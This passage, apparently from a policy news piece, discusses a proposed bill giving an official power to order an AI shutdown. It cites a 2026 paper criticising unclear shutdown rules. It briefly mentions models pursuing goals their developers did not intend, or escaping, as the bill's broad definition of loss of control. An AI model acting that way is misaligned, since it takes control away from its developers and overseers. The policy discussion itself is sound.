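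Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year. It was still a proposal in October, when Frazier and Lisa Klaassen argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who should order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it would be justified. The bill does name the official who would give the order, but it defines loss of control very broadly. The definition includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover many minor failures as well as an escape.
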